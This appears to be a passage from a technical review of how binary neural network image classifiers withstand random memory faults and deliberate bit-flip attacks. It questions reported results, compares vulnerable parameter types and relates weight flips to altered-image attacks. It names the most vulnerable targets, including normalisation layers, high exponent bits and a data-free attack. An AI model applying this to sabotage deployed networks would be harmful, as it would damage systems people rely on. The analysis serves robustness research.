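They describe the experiment in two sentences and a footnote, where they say they followed the recipe of the *RA-BNN* preprint. They don't name the dataset or the binary layers, or give the clean accuracy. The dataset probably wasn't CIFAR-10, because Rakin and colleagues' binary ResNet-18 scored 91.1% there, and losing 96.5% of that would leave 3.2%, far below the 10% expected from guessing. ImageNet and CIFAR-100 are both consistent with the reported loss, but switching between them wouldn't explain the gap, because Rakin and colleagues' binary network still had 15.5% accuracy on CIFAR-100 after 5,000 flips.

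It is also unclear which weights the attack flipped. The method ranks weights by size, but stored binary weights are all +1 or −1. If every candidate was binary, the ranking must have been arbitrary or based on something else, such as the real-valued copies kept from training. Either way, each flip would have changed a filter's sums only slightly. It is hard to see how five such changes could remove 90% of a network's correct answers.

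The recipe makes the first layer binary, but the result would be easier to understand if that layer were still in full precision, as in most binary networks. Its largest weights could then stand out in the ranking, and each can dominate a filter that detects edges or colours. Even this would not fully explain the result, since the same attack removed only 41.9% of a full-precision ResNet-18's correct answers after five flips.

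If Galil and colleagues did flip only binary weights, the gradient search in *RA-BNN* must have missed bits that do far more damage. That is possible, because the search isn't always the best attack even on full-precision networks. On VGG-11, Galil and colleagues' method did slightly more damage with 3 flips than the gradient search did with 17. But a thousandfold difference would be surprising, so flips to full-precision numbers seem the more likely cause. Rakin and colleagues have released their code, so someone could fairly easily run both attacks on one network, count flips in binary and full-precision weights separately, and add random flips for comparison.

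### The numbers that aren't binary

Memory faults in general do the most harm to the parts of a binary network that keep higher precision. *ZOBNN* (Ghavami, Shahidzadeh and colleagues, 2024) simulated random faults. With one bit in 10,000 flipped, a full-precision network gave random answers, while the binary version's accuracy fell by about half. Faults in the binary convolutions did the least damage. Accuracy fell much sooner when faults hit the last layer or the normalisation layers, which rescale the numbers passing between convolutions. Storing these parameters as integers with a limited range improved accuracy by up to 32% at the one-in-10,000 fault rate.

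In a binary ResNet-18 of the usual design, the few weights left at full precision take up two-thirds of the memory. A random flip therefore has a 2-in-3 chance of hitting one of these weights and about a 1-in-48 chance of hitting the highest exponent bit of one, compared with 1 in 32 in a full-precision network. Most of the binary network's advantage under random faults must then come from its smaller memory, which has one-eleventh as many bits and so one-eleventh as many faults.

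*Fault Injection in Native Logic-in-Memory Computation on Neuromorphic Hardware* (Staudigl, Fetz and colleagues, 2023) tested nine binary ImageNet networks and found that they tolerate some random flips. It put faults only into the results of binary operations and assumed that everything else worked correctly, so it did not test the weakest parts.

An attacker can target these parts. In an 8-bit ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, Abumandour and colleagues found that a single random flip in the high-precision numbers typically lowered accuracy by 75 percentage points, while a flip in the 8-bit weights did not lower it. Their attack can use a flip anywhere in the high-precision numbers, so it needs neither the weights nor any images. On a real server, it took about half a minute and reduced the network's accuracy from 95.9% to 10.1%. In simulation, it also succeeded in at least 94.6% of runs on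 ResNets with 4-bit weights. They tested no binary networks, but the attack does not depend on how many bits the ordinary weights have.

The *RA-BNN* networks have binary first and last layers, which removes the largest of these targets. If the networks have normalisation layers, as binary networks normally do, those layers are still targets. The reported sizes count only one bit per weight, and the attack flips only weights, so the 5,000-flip result doesn't cover faults in normalisation.

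### Flipped weights and altered images

A binary network's resistance to flipped weights is weak evidence about its resistance to altered images. In a layer that adds up $n$ binary products, the sum typically has a size of about $\sqrt n$. Flipping one weight changes the sum by 2, or $2/\sqrt n$ times its typical size. If an altered image reverses a fraction $q$ of the layer's inputs, and every reversal moves the sum in the same harmful direction, the sum changes by $2qn$, or $2q\sqrt n$ times its typical size.

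| Products in the sum | One flipped weight | 5% of inputs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| 576 | 0.08 | 2.4 |
| 2,304 | 0.04 | 4.8 |

Widening the layer halves the effect of the flipped weight and doubles the worst-case effect of the altered image, so the reason a wider network resists weight flips doesn't apply to altered images. A wider network isn't necessarily easier to fool with altered images, though, because training can change how many inputs an attacker manages to reverse.

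An attacker can alter an image without write access to the network's memory, but the change affects only that image, whereas a flipped weight affects every image until someone reloads the network. A device can detect flipped weights by regularly checking its memory against a stored checksum, but this does not protect against altered images.

*Stealthy Attack on Algorithmic-Protected DNNs via Smart Bit Flipping* (2021) describes how an attacker can choose bit flips that make a network easier to fool with altered images while preserving its accuracy on unaltered ones. Rakin and colleagues measured only accuracy on unaltered images, which wouldn't reveal this kind of damage.
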